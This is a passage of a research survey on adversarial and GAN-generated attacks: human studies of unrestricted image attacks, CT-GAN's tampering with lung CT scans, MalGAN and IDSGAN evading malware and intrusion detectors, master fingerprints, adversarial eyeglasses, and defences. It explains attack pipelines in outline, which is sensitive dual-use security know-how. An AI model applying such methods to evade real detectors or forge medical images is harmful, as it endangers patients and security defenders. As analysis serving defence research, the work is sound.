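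Perceptual measures such as LPIPS compare a picture with its original, which the viewer does not normally see. FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it cannot show whether a particular picture looks tampered with.

### SCOOTER's definition and method

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out a definition that people's judgements can test. It starts from a photograph $x$ that has one correct label and that the target model $f$ classifies correctly. The attacker turns it into $x'$ by a method with no fixed limit on pixel changes. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

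1. The label that people most often give $x'$ is the one they most often give $x$.
2. The target model gives $x'$ a different label from the one people give it.
3. The average ratings of how real the pictures look satisfy $|\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]| \le \Delta$.

The third condition compares attacked pictures with the collection the originals came from, so a blurry picture can meet it if the originals are blurry too. The definition excludes pictures generated from scratch because they have no original.

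The study tested six attacks, none of which uses a GAN, on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change a photograph's colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models.

Participants first had to pass a five-picture colour-blindness test without an error and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Anyone who failed two of the six attention checks was excluded. For SemAdv, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people and kept 74. In total, 346 people supplied 34,600 ratings.

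In an equivalence test, the starting hypothesis is that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Suppose real pictures average 0.9 and attacked ones 0.8. If the margin of error on the difference is 0.05, the difference is at most 0.15 and the attack passes. If the margin is 0.15, the difference could be 0.25 and the attack fails. An ordinary significance test would not have suited the purpose because its starting hypothesis is that the ratings are the same, so an attack could "pass" when a small or careless study failed to detect a difference.

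Fazlija and colleagues took the tolerance of 0.2 from the first three experiments. For each attack, they drew 50 participants at random 50 million times, and the average rating of the untouched photographs never differed from the full group's by more than 0.2.

### All six attacks failed

| Attack | Method | Attack success rate | Rating of real pictures | Rating of attacked pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
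| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | 0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | 1.0 | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.9 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance. A seventh attack, built on other models and transferred to this one, had a gap of 1.0 but fooled the model only 3.6% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate is unrelated to its visibility. That is hard to judge from so few attacks, but the most successful of the six was also the most visible, and the least successful was the least visible.

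The choice of target probably made the attacks easier to see, since adversarial training forces an attacker to make larger changes. The participants also knew they were looking for modified pictures and had just practised on examples. The study therefore shows that people can spot these attacks when they look for them, and such attacks are harder to hide from someone searching than from someone glancing casually. Participants did not name the objects, so the first condition of the definition remains untested.

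The automatic scores nearly reversed the human ranking. A combination of eight measures put NCF first and AdvPP second to last. Part of this reversal may be due to sample size, because one of the eight measures is the Fréchet distance, used in FID, which tends to be higher (worse) for small collections. AdvPP had produced about 240 successful pictures and NCF more than 2,700.

Comparing scores picture by picture avoids that problem, but the scores still matched people's ratings poorly. Of 15 measures that compare a picture with its original, TOPIQ agreed best with people overall. Its rank correlation with their ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv.

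GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts pictures, did better as a cheap first check. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and 89% to 95% of the pictures from four attacks as modified, but it flagged only 61% of ACA's pictures and 29% of AdvPP's. It can therefore be used to reject crude attacks, but passing its check does not show that people would fail to notice an attack.

### CT-GAN and radiologists who suspected nothing

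People who examine images for work are not usually looking for forgeries. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested three radiologists in that position. Its attack adds signs of lung cancer to a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, or removes them. The attacker wants to mislead the doctor too, so the experiment tests whether people suspect tampering, not whether they still interpret the image correctly.

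CT-GAN consists of two conditional GANs, one trained on large nodules (the round growths that can indicate cancer) and the other on tiny benign ones. The attack runs automatically:

1. Choose a location in the scan and cut out a small cube around it.
2. Blank the centre of the cube.
3. Have the generator fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue, with a nodule or without one.
4. Add noise like that of the original scan, blend the edges and paste the cube back.

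In the blind trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that Mirsky and colleagues had altered 60 of them. The screening software had won a million-dollar competition for detecting lung cancer.

| Diagnosis | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added, diagnosed as cancer | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed, diagnosed as healthy | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
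| Untouched, diagnosed correctly | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The radiologists were thus wrong about 99% of the scans with added cancer and 90% of those with cancer removed. They were almost always right about untouched scans, so the tampering caused the errors. Mirsky and colleagues give slightly different summary figures (94% in one place and 95.8% in another for removals). They also write that the attack fooled the software every time, although the software still found cancer in four of the altered scans. Afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise around one removal.

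After being warned about the attack, the radiologists examined 20 more scans. Their error rate fell to 60% or 70% for added cancer but was still 87% or 90% for removed cancer (the paper gives different figures in different places). Together they recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly reported 5 removals at 23 untouched places. A good removal leaves only ordinary-looking tissue, so a suspicious doctor has no fake nodule to inspect.

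To find out whether the GAN was necessary, Mirsky and colleagues also pasted real nodules into healthy scans. One radiologist identified all ten of these forgeries but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their noise did not match the scan's. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this failure with CT-GAN's near-perfect success against radiologists who had no warning. A fair comparison would use CT-GAN's 60% or 70% success rate after the warning, which still favours the GAN.

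Only three radiologists took part, but they agreed closely with one another. The attack requires access to the scans, which Mirsky and colleagues obtained in a covert test of a working hospital's network.

An attacker may no longer need to train a GAN to fake medical images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, made chest X-rays with two general-purpose image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Four radiologists who were looking for fakes caught 45% of them and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real X-rays. Some GANs are less convincing than CT-GAN. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, clinicians almost always recognised the output of CycleGAN, which translates one kind of picture into another. They took more than three quarters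 of the diffusion-generated images for real or merely retouched ones.

### Generated faces against chance

Faces are the best-studied case of pictures generated from scratch. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, on a mix of StyleGAN3 faces and photographs from FFHQ. Some participants first had five minutes of training, which pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth and gave feedback on ten practice faces.

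| Group | Fakes detected, one face at a time | Correct choices, fake beside photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 31% | 42% |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 64% |

In the second column, untrained people scored below the 50% that guessing would give, so they picked the real photograph as the fake more often than not. The first column has no fixed chance level, because someone who calls every face real detects no fakes. The published averages imply that untrained people called roughly 45% of the real photographs fake, but only 31% of the fakes. Training brought ordinary people only up to chance, but it raised super-recognisers clearly above it.

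Accuracy varied widely across other experiments. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants judging portraits were right 54% of the time. The 1,664 participants in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) averaged 85.2% on faces from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that people correctly identified 76% of generated pictures and 74% of photographs, but accuracy on individual generated pictures ranged from 32% to 99%.

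Because the range is so wide, the choice of pictures can decide the result. A team led by the psychologist James Dunn removed faces with obvious flaws before testing 125 people. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *People Are Overconfident About Spotting AI Faces*, participants with average face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance.

The choice of real photographs probably also affects how well people detect fakes. Gray and colleagues used real faces from FFHQ, the dataset on which StyleGAN3 was trained, so their fakes shared the real faces' framing and lighting. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* also used FFHQ photographs, but its fakes came from general-purpose generators, whose images have a distinct style. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, combined FFHQ photographs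 with faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and their participants also did better than chance.

Generators are also improving. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that, for pictures of all kinds, US adults recognise about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular generator, but 54% of those from models released since 2025. Training may restore some of this lost accuracy. Macdonald (2026) describes in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* a study in which learning the right visual cues nearly doubled people's accuracy.

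### Why a fake can look real and an edited photograph look edited

A face generator can produce any face, and its training makes typical ones more likely. Gray and colleagues cite the explanation that generated faces seem real because they are unusually average, which makes them feel familiar. No part of a generated face has to match an existing picture, and researchers can discard the failures before showing the faces to participants.

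An attack on a photograph has far less freedom, because it must change the model's answer while keeping the object recognisable. The changes that do this best may be ones that a camera could not produce. In one of SCOOTER's examples, NCF gave a picture of a green lizard a conspicuous red colouring. DiffAttack left some textures unnaturally smooth and distorted written text, and AdvPP deformed parts of the background. Viewers can also compare the altered parts of a photograph with the untouched parts, as they could with the pasted nodules.

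However, people do not always notice that an image has been edited. CT-GAN's alterations looked real because the generator took the surrounding tissue into account. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists identified 56.1% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those also based on a real, healthy X-ray, which presumably supplied believable anatomy and texture. Neither CT-GAN nor the X-ray generators had to optimise their images to fool a classifier, so that requirement may reduce realism more than editing does.

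SCOOTER had no comparison group of photographs that had passed through the same diffusion models without an attack, so some of what the participants noticed may have come from encoding and decoding alone.

The same uncertainty applies to attacks that generate a picture from scratch. The face experiments used generators trained only for realism. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues retrained BigGAN for targeted attacks, which sharply lowered its picture quality. People would probably find such pictures much easier to spot than an ordinary StyleGAN face.

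## Tests on malware, network and biometric systems, and records of real attacks

Nobody looks at most of the files and connections that security software checks, so an attack on such software seldom has to look natural, but it does have to keep working. Altering a program's code may crash it, whereas an image with altered pixels is still an image. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of a program that writes to a file. If an attacker replaces the write command with a read command, the program does something else, and the attacker can't try a smaller change first because no command lies between the two. They also point out that security software has real adversaries, such as ransomware developers who earn nothing if an antivirus product stops them, whereas few image classifiers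 have such adversaries.

### MalGAN

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, introduced MalGAN, which alters the description of a malicious program until a detector classifies it as harmless. The detector represents each program as a list of 160 ones and zeros, each recording whether the program calls a particular operating-system function, such as the one that writes to a file. The attacker knows which functions are on the list and can see how the detector classifies any program, but knows nothing else about the detector.

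The generator reads the list $m$ for one malicious program, together with ten random numbers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each function. Rounding these numbers gives a list $o'$ of suggested functions. The altered list is

$$m' = m \lor o',$$

which has a one wherever either list has a one. The generator can therefore add functions but never remove them. Hu and Tan chose this rule because a program that loses its ability to write files, for example, may stop working. Suppose a program calls the first and third of five functions, and the generator outputs 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. The altered program then calls every function except the fourth.

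The generator learns from a substitute detector, a surrogate that the attacker trains to copy the real detector's verdicts. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator alters a batch of malware.
2. The real detector labels the altered malware and a batch of harmless programs.
3. The substitute detector learns to give the same labels.
4. The generator learns to lower the substitute's estimate of the probability that the altered programs are malware.

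The last step uses the unrounded outputs for functions that the original program lacks, because rounding blocks the gradient. Unlike an ordinary GAN, MalGAN has no network that checks whether its output looks real.

Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and tested six kinds of detector. The table shows the share of test malware detected when the attacker and the detector were trained on different programs.

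| Detector | Original malware | After MalGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Logistic regression | 91.8% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 92.0% | 2.1% |
| Support vector machine | 92.8% | 0% |
| Neural network | 94.4% | 0% |
| Vote of all five | 94.5% | 0% |

Hu and Tan also tried an older attack, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, which uses a surrogate model's gradient to add one feature at a time. The random forest still detected 91% of the test malware. Updating the surrogate during this attack reduced detection to 46% on the programs used for training, but only to 90% on new ones. MalGAN's generator evidently learned additions that also work on new programs.

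The result does not hold for every detector. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) retested Hu and Tan's architecture, which evaded detection 77% of the time on one dataset but never evaded an Android malware detector. Unstable GAN training may explain the failures, since the paper suggests that a Wasserstein GAN might do better.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objects that Hu and Tan's attacker has to know the target's full feature list. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker can discover what kind of feature the detector uses by changing function names in test programs and watching the verdicts. That is plausible for a detector that uses only function names, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that security classifiers usually combine several kinds of feature.

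### Network traffic

Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, applied a similar design to intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Their dataset, NSL-KDD, describes each connection with 41 features. The generator leaves alone the features that define an attack and may change the rest. For denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a machine with traffic, this reduced detection from between 73% and 85%, depending on the detector, to less than 2%. (For two other kinds of attack, the detectors caught at most 13% even before any changes, so evasion there means little.)

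When Lin and colleagues fixed 12 more features, detection of the denial-of-service attacks rose again, to between 0.6% and 71%. One detector that had caught 77% of the original attacks still caught 71% of the altered ones. The attack's success therefore depends on which features an attacker can really change, and the experiment probably allowed too many. IDSGAN fixes the features that summarise the past two seconds of traffic to a machine but changes those that summarise the past 100 connections. If a flood makes more than 100 connections in two seconds, both sets of features describe the same flood and cannot differ much. The generator may have produced records that no real traffic could match. Lin and colleagues altered only the dataset's records and sent no traffic.

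Their generator also needs the detector's verdict on every training batch. An attacker can buy an antivirus product and test it privately, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network detectors are not designed for outsiders to query.

### A list of features is not a program

The main objection to both experiments is that they stop at the features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, state it formally. Let $z$ be a real program and $\varphi$ the function that turns it into a feature list $x = \varphi(z)$. An attack such as MalGAN finds a change $\delta$ for which the detector misclassifies $x + \delta$. The attacker then needs an actual modification $T$ of the program that produces this list. In general, what results is

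$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for side-effect features, which appear only because the program has to remain valid.

Suppose a detector adds up scores and treats a positive total as malware. The attacker wants to add a map display, which lowers the score by 0.5, but the code for the map also has to request the phone's location, which raises the score by 0.7. The map feature alone would help the attacker, but the finished program scores 0.2 higher and is more likely to be detected. This side effect, $\eta$, is zero for images because an attacker can set each pixel independently, so an attack's success on images is weak evidence that it will work on software.

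Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the program must keep its function, the change must survive any clean-up before classification, and the result must look plausible to an analyst. They prove that a successful change to the feature list is necessary for a real attack but not sufficient. It would be sufficient if the attacker could also produce a valid program for every permitted feature list.

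Papers disagree about how far MalGAN falls short of producing working malware. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) and *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) both object that Hu and Tan gave no way to turn the altered feature lists back into programs. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), which covers malicious PDFs, accepts MalGAN as a realisable attack because adding a feature to a PDF only requires adding the corresponding object. MalGAN's rule of only adding features makes a working file more likely, but it doesn't rule out side effects.

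*Phantomware* (2026) notes that a detector may recognise every working variant of a malicious program, in which case an attacker cannot evade it by modifying the program. Only tests on real files can show how often this happens.

### Tests on real files

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors without using a GAN. Their method copies pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one so that the copied code never runs. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and chooses pieces that lower its score even after their side effects are counted. The targets were DREBIN, a well-known detector, and Sec-SVM, a version hardened so that an attacker has to change more features. Excluding apps on which the code-copying software failed, the attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app that either detector had caught, usually within minutes. They also checked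 that the altered apps installed and started, but not that every function still worked.

The feature-space objection therefore applies to MalGAN's evidence, but it doesn't show that malware detectors are safe. The hardened detector also missed more malware before any attack. It caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while the ordinary version caught 5,330 (90%).

GANs have also produced working malware files. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a system called GAPGAN generates data to append to a malicious file, which leaves the original program intact. *MalFox* (2020) describes a GAN whose generator chooses a series of changes, which a separate editor then applies to the file. The paper reports tests of the modified files on VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus products on each uploaded file.

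*Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (2023) reports that MalFox achieved at least 99% evasion against twelve laboratory classifiers. On the online scanner, it reports an average detection rate of 29.7% and evasion rate of 56.2%. These two figures don't add up to 100%, probably because the evasion rate measures the fall from the original detection rate, which would then have been about 68%. Evasion was much lower against real products than in the laboratory, though the survey calls the laboratory result a stunning display of power. An attacker also can't tell from an average over many products whether the file will get past the one on a victim's computer.

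Generators other than GANs can also help malware evade detection. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) used a language model, trained on the bytes of harmless files, to write data to append to malware. The altered malware evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads raw files, in 73% of cases on average. The study checked more carefully than most that the altered malware still worked. It excluded more than 90% of the original dataset because those samples didn't work even before the attack, then compared behaviour reports for the original and altered versions of 6,037 samples.

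*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Samples* (2023) finds that most attacks on Windows malware detectors preserve only the file format and don't ensure that the program still runs or does harm. Real products can be harder to evade than research models. The attack in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* was developed against two research classifiers and evaded an average of 12 of the 70 detectors on VirusTotal.

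### Retraining the detector

Hu and Tan also retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output, and it then detected every altered program. One more training pass for the generator brought detection back to zero. They repeated this cycle ten times with the same result. Dunn and colleagues' image generator had similar success over 30 rounds of retraining.

Detection rates that jump between 0% and 100% suggest that the generator made much the same additions to most programs. The detector could learn these additions as a signature, and the generator could then replace them. If so, the defender fails partly because it keeps retraining on the latest signature. Hu and Tan argue that the attacker has the advantage, because antivirus companies need time to collect and label new malware, while an attacker can start retraining as soon as an update appears. To use this advantage, the attacker needs a copy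 of each update, enough queries to imitate it, and a way to build the new programs.

The choice of retraining examples also matters. *URET* (2023) compares two kinds of training example for a detector of the machine-generated domain names that some malware uses: feature lists altered with PGD and actual altered domain names.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 19% |
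| With altered feature lists | 82% | 29% |
| With altered domain names | 92% | 45% |

Training on altered feature lists may have taught the detector to resist changes that no real domain name can have, making it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Training on real examples helped more and did not reduce that accuracy, but the detector still misclassified more than half of its inputs under attack.

### One fingerprint that matches many people

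Fingerprint readers on phones are so small that they capture only part of a fingerprint. The phone therefore stores several partial prints and accepts a new one if it matches any of them. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) looked for a single artificial print that would match as many people as possible.

They trained a Wasserstein GAN on fingerprint images and then searched its latent space with CMA-ES, a method that needs no gradient. At each step, the search draws a group of latent vectors of 100 numbers each, generates a print from each vector and counts how many people the print matches. It then draws the next group from around the best vectors, taking into account which numbers tend to change together in successful ones. Each search ran for three days.

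A fingerprint matcher has a setting for its false-match rate, the probability that it wrongly accepts two prints from different fingers as a match. Bontrager and colleagues optimised their prints on half of a dataset of 720 people, with 12 partial prints each, and tested them on the other half. They targeted VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, and also tried the prints made for it on two matchers they had not used in the search.

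The table shows the share of people that one print matched. The "random print" column is a rough baseline that assumes an ordinary print gets 12 independent chances to match each person at the stated rate.

| False-match setting | Random print | VeriFinger | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 31.4% | 25.3% |

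Bontrager and colleagues consider a false match rate of 0.1% realistic and 1% too lax for real use. At 0.1%, one GAN-generated print matched 81 of the 360 test people (22.5%). The best single print from earlier work, which did not use a GAN, matched 6.6%, and a set of five such prints matched 30.7%. At the strictest setting, the earlier print did slightly better than the GAN's, matching 1.9% of people compared with 1.1%.

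The prints transferred poorly between matchers. Bontrager and colleagues say that on Bozorth3 their print did about 30 times better than an average fingerprint, but they compare its match rate per person with a false-match rate per pair of prints. Against the baseline in the table, the advantage is less than threefold. The true advantage lies between these two figures, because 12 prints from the same finger resemble one another and don't give 12 independent chances of a match. Another print, from a GAN trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23.1% of people on Bozorth3 at the 0.1% setting but only 0.8% on Innovatrics.

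The experiment gave images directly to matching software. A thief would have to make a physical copy that the phone's sensor accepts, and nobody tested that step. Unlike someone copying a particular person's print, however, the thief would not need any information about the owner's finger.

### Printed eyeglasses and face recognition

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues tested a physical attack on face recognition. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that they used gradient descent to compute a pattern for the frame of a pair of glasses, restricted to colours that a printer can reproduce. The recognisers could identify five members of their laboratory and five celebrities. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), the researchers stuck the printed pattern onto real frames and photographed the wearers again. The glasses fooled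 the recognisers, which either failed to identify the wearer or reported somebody else.

A later version used a GAN whose discriminator learned what real eyeglass frames look like from a large collection of pictures. The generator was trained to produce frames that the discriminator would accept as real and that would also fool the face recogniser. The frames need to look real because people will see them. A brightly patterned frame is conspicuous, but it gives the wearer an innocent explanation that a printed patch of static would not.

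The demonstration took place under favourable conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues classify it as an attack with full knowledge of the model, and note that it was not robust to certain lighting or camera distances. The system also had to distinguish only ten people, which is very different from searching among thousands.

A deployed system processes an image before it reaches the recogniser, and this can make an attack fail. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, altered 3,000 celebrity photographs with gradient-based attacks and varied the software that finds and crops the face, but kept the recogniser the attacks had been built on. An attack called LowKey succeeded every time when the attack and the system used the same face finder. Its success rate was 22% with one mismatched pair of face finders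 but stayed above 95% with some others. An attacker can partly compensate by optimising over several face finders at once, which improved success by up to 27%.

Croft and colleagues used open-source components, not a commercial product. Na and colleagues' GAN attack fooled Clarifai, a commercial service, but it used uploaded images. Neither experiment shows how well printed glasses would work at a guarded entrance.

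### What records of real attacks contain

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. The team included researchers from Meta and Norton. In a talk on the paper, the team said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

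Apruzzese and colleagues then examined data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades and no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

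This is useful evidence about ordinary criminals, but the sample would miss the best attacks. It contained pages that the detector was unsure about. The experts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, which is the result a well-optimised attack aims for. An altered file or web page also doesn't show whether its author used a gradient, a GAN or guesswork. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle whether real attackers compute gradients, writing that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

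They also give reasons why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Its final response draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not learn which attempt caused which result. This would seriously hinder any method that, like MalGAN, needs a clear verdict on every sample.

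Expertise can also replace optimisation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. *Against All Odds* (2020), an account of a malware contest, observes that attacks often exploit simple but effective weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run a similar search by trying changes at random.

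The engineering may cost more than the optimisation. In their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. The additions that MalGAN's retrained detectors learned so quickly may have been such a feature. Researchers have seldom counted these costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

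Kathrin Grosse presented a survey of people who work with machine learning at a 2022 research seminar. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise the typical response, when asked whether they secure their models, as "Why do so?" This low concern is weak evidence of low risk, since people who don't look for attacks are unlikely to find them.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists real-world cases, but *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews them and finds that some were demonstrations by academics, occasionally against production systems but without malice. Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar example of an attack on a deployed malware detector. In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass the antivirus product Cylance. Such cases prove that a deployed system is vulnerable, but not that criminals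 exploit the weakness.

Later papers repeat the finding of no real attacks without adding new observations. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense* (2026) both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for it. The 2026 paper is therefore not evidence that attackers' habits have stayed the same since 2022, and cheaper tools could have changed them.

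Rosenberg and colleagues mention deepfakes, which can be used for financial fraud or false news, as one of the few areas of computer vision with real adversaries. Using a fake face or voice is not necessarily an attack on a machine-learning model, however. A scammer who puts a GAN-generated portrait on a false profile deceives the people who see it without having to fool a classifier. It is an attack on a model only if the portrait also has to get past an automatic check, such as a detector of synthetic images or a face-recognition system.

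## Tests of defences against generated attacks

Hu and Tan's retrained malware detector looked perfect until they gave MalGAN's generator one more training pass. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as an attack built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker has to respect only the limits stated for the defence, such as a maximum perturbation.

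Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attacks could not find them because the gradient was useless. Six of the seven failed completely against adaptive attacks and one failed partially. Each cause of a useless gradient has its own remedy:

- A rounding step has no gradient. The attacker runs the defence normally in the forward direction and replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
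- A random step gives a different gradient each time. The attacker averages over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- A long loop makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Warning signs in a test of a defence include a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, and a success rate that hardly rises when the attacker is allowed to make much larger changes.

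### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attacker's own objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

In adversarial training with PGD, the attack searches for the perturbations of each batch of pictures that most increase the network's error, and the network learns to classify the perturbed pictures correctly. This defence was one of the two in the 2018 tests that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8 brightness levels, about what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

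The inner maximum covers only pictures within $\varepsilon$ of a training picture. Shifting a thin black line on a white background by one pixel changes some pixels by the full range from white to black, more than three times the budget of 0.3 used on MNIST. The objective therefore does not cover the shifted line, although people would see it as the same drawing. A digit that a GAN generates from scratch is usually at least that far from every training picture.

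*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained on different attacks. One of these attacks, spatial distortion, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

| Attack used in training | No attack | Pixel changes up to 8 levels | Changes of Euclidean length up to 1 | Spatial distortion |
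|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Changes of limited Euclidean length | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial distortion | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

Each network resists the attack it was trained on but does much worse against at least one other attack. A distorted photograph is still close to a real one, so there is little reason to expect a network that fails on it to resist entirely new pictures.

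Certified defences have the same gap. Song and colleagues fooled two certified MNIST models by searching an AC-GAN, without contradicting either model's proof. A certificate for the generated picture itself would not help, because it shows that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model classifies a generated 3 as an 8, the certificate may guarantee that it also classifies every nearby picture as an 8.

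### Training with a generator in the loop

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, let the inner search use a generator $G$. It looks for two latent vectors whose pictures are close together but get very different answers from the classifier $f_\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mu \max_{z,z'} L\big(f_\theta(G(z)), f_\theta(G(z'))\big) + \frac{1-\mu}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

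$$\text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\varepsilon.$$

The weight $\mu$ balances agreement on these pairs against ordinary accuracy. The limit on distance depends on the permitted perturbation $\varepsilon$ and on $\eta$, the largest distance from a real picture to the nearest one that the generator can produce. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$. A real picture $x$ is at most 1 from some generated picture $G(z)$, and its perturbed version is at most 1.5 from $x$, so the perturbed version is at most 2.5 from $G(z)$. The generated picture nearest to the perturbed version is therefore also at most 2.5 from it, and the two generated pictures are at most 5 apart. A poor generator with $\eta = 3$ raises the limit to 9, and the classifier may then have to give the same answer to pictures of different digits.

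This argument limits the distance between pictures and not the difference between the classifier's answers. A classifier could agree on every generated pair and still misread a real digit covered with faint static, because the generator cannot produce static. That may be why the practical version combines both kinds of training. Jalal and colleagues started from an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, took one training step on 50 pairs from the generator, ran five epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated this about ten times. (Their generator for MNIST was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, not a GAN.)

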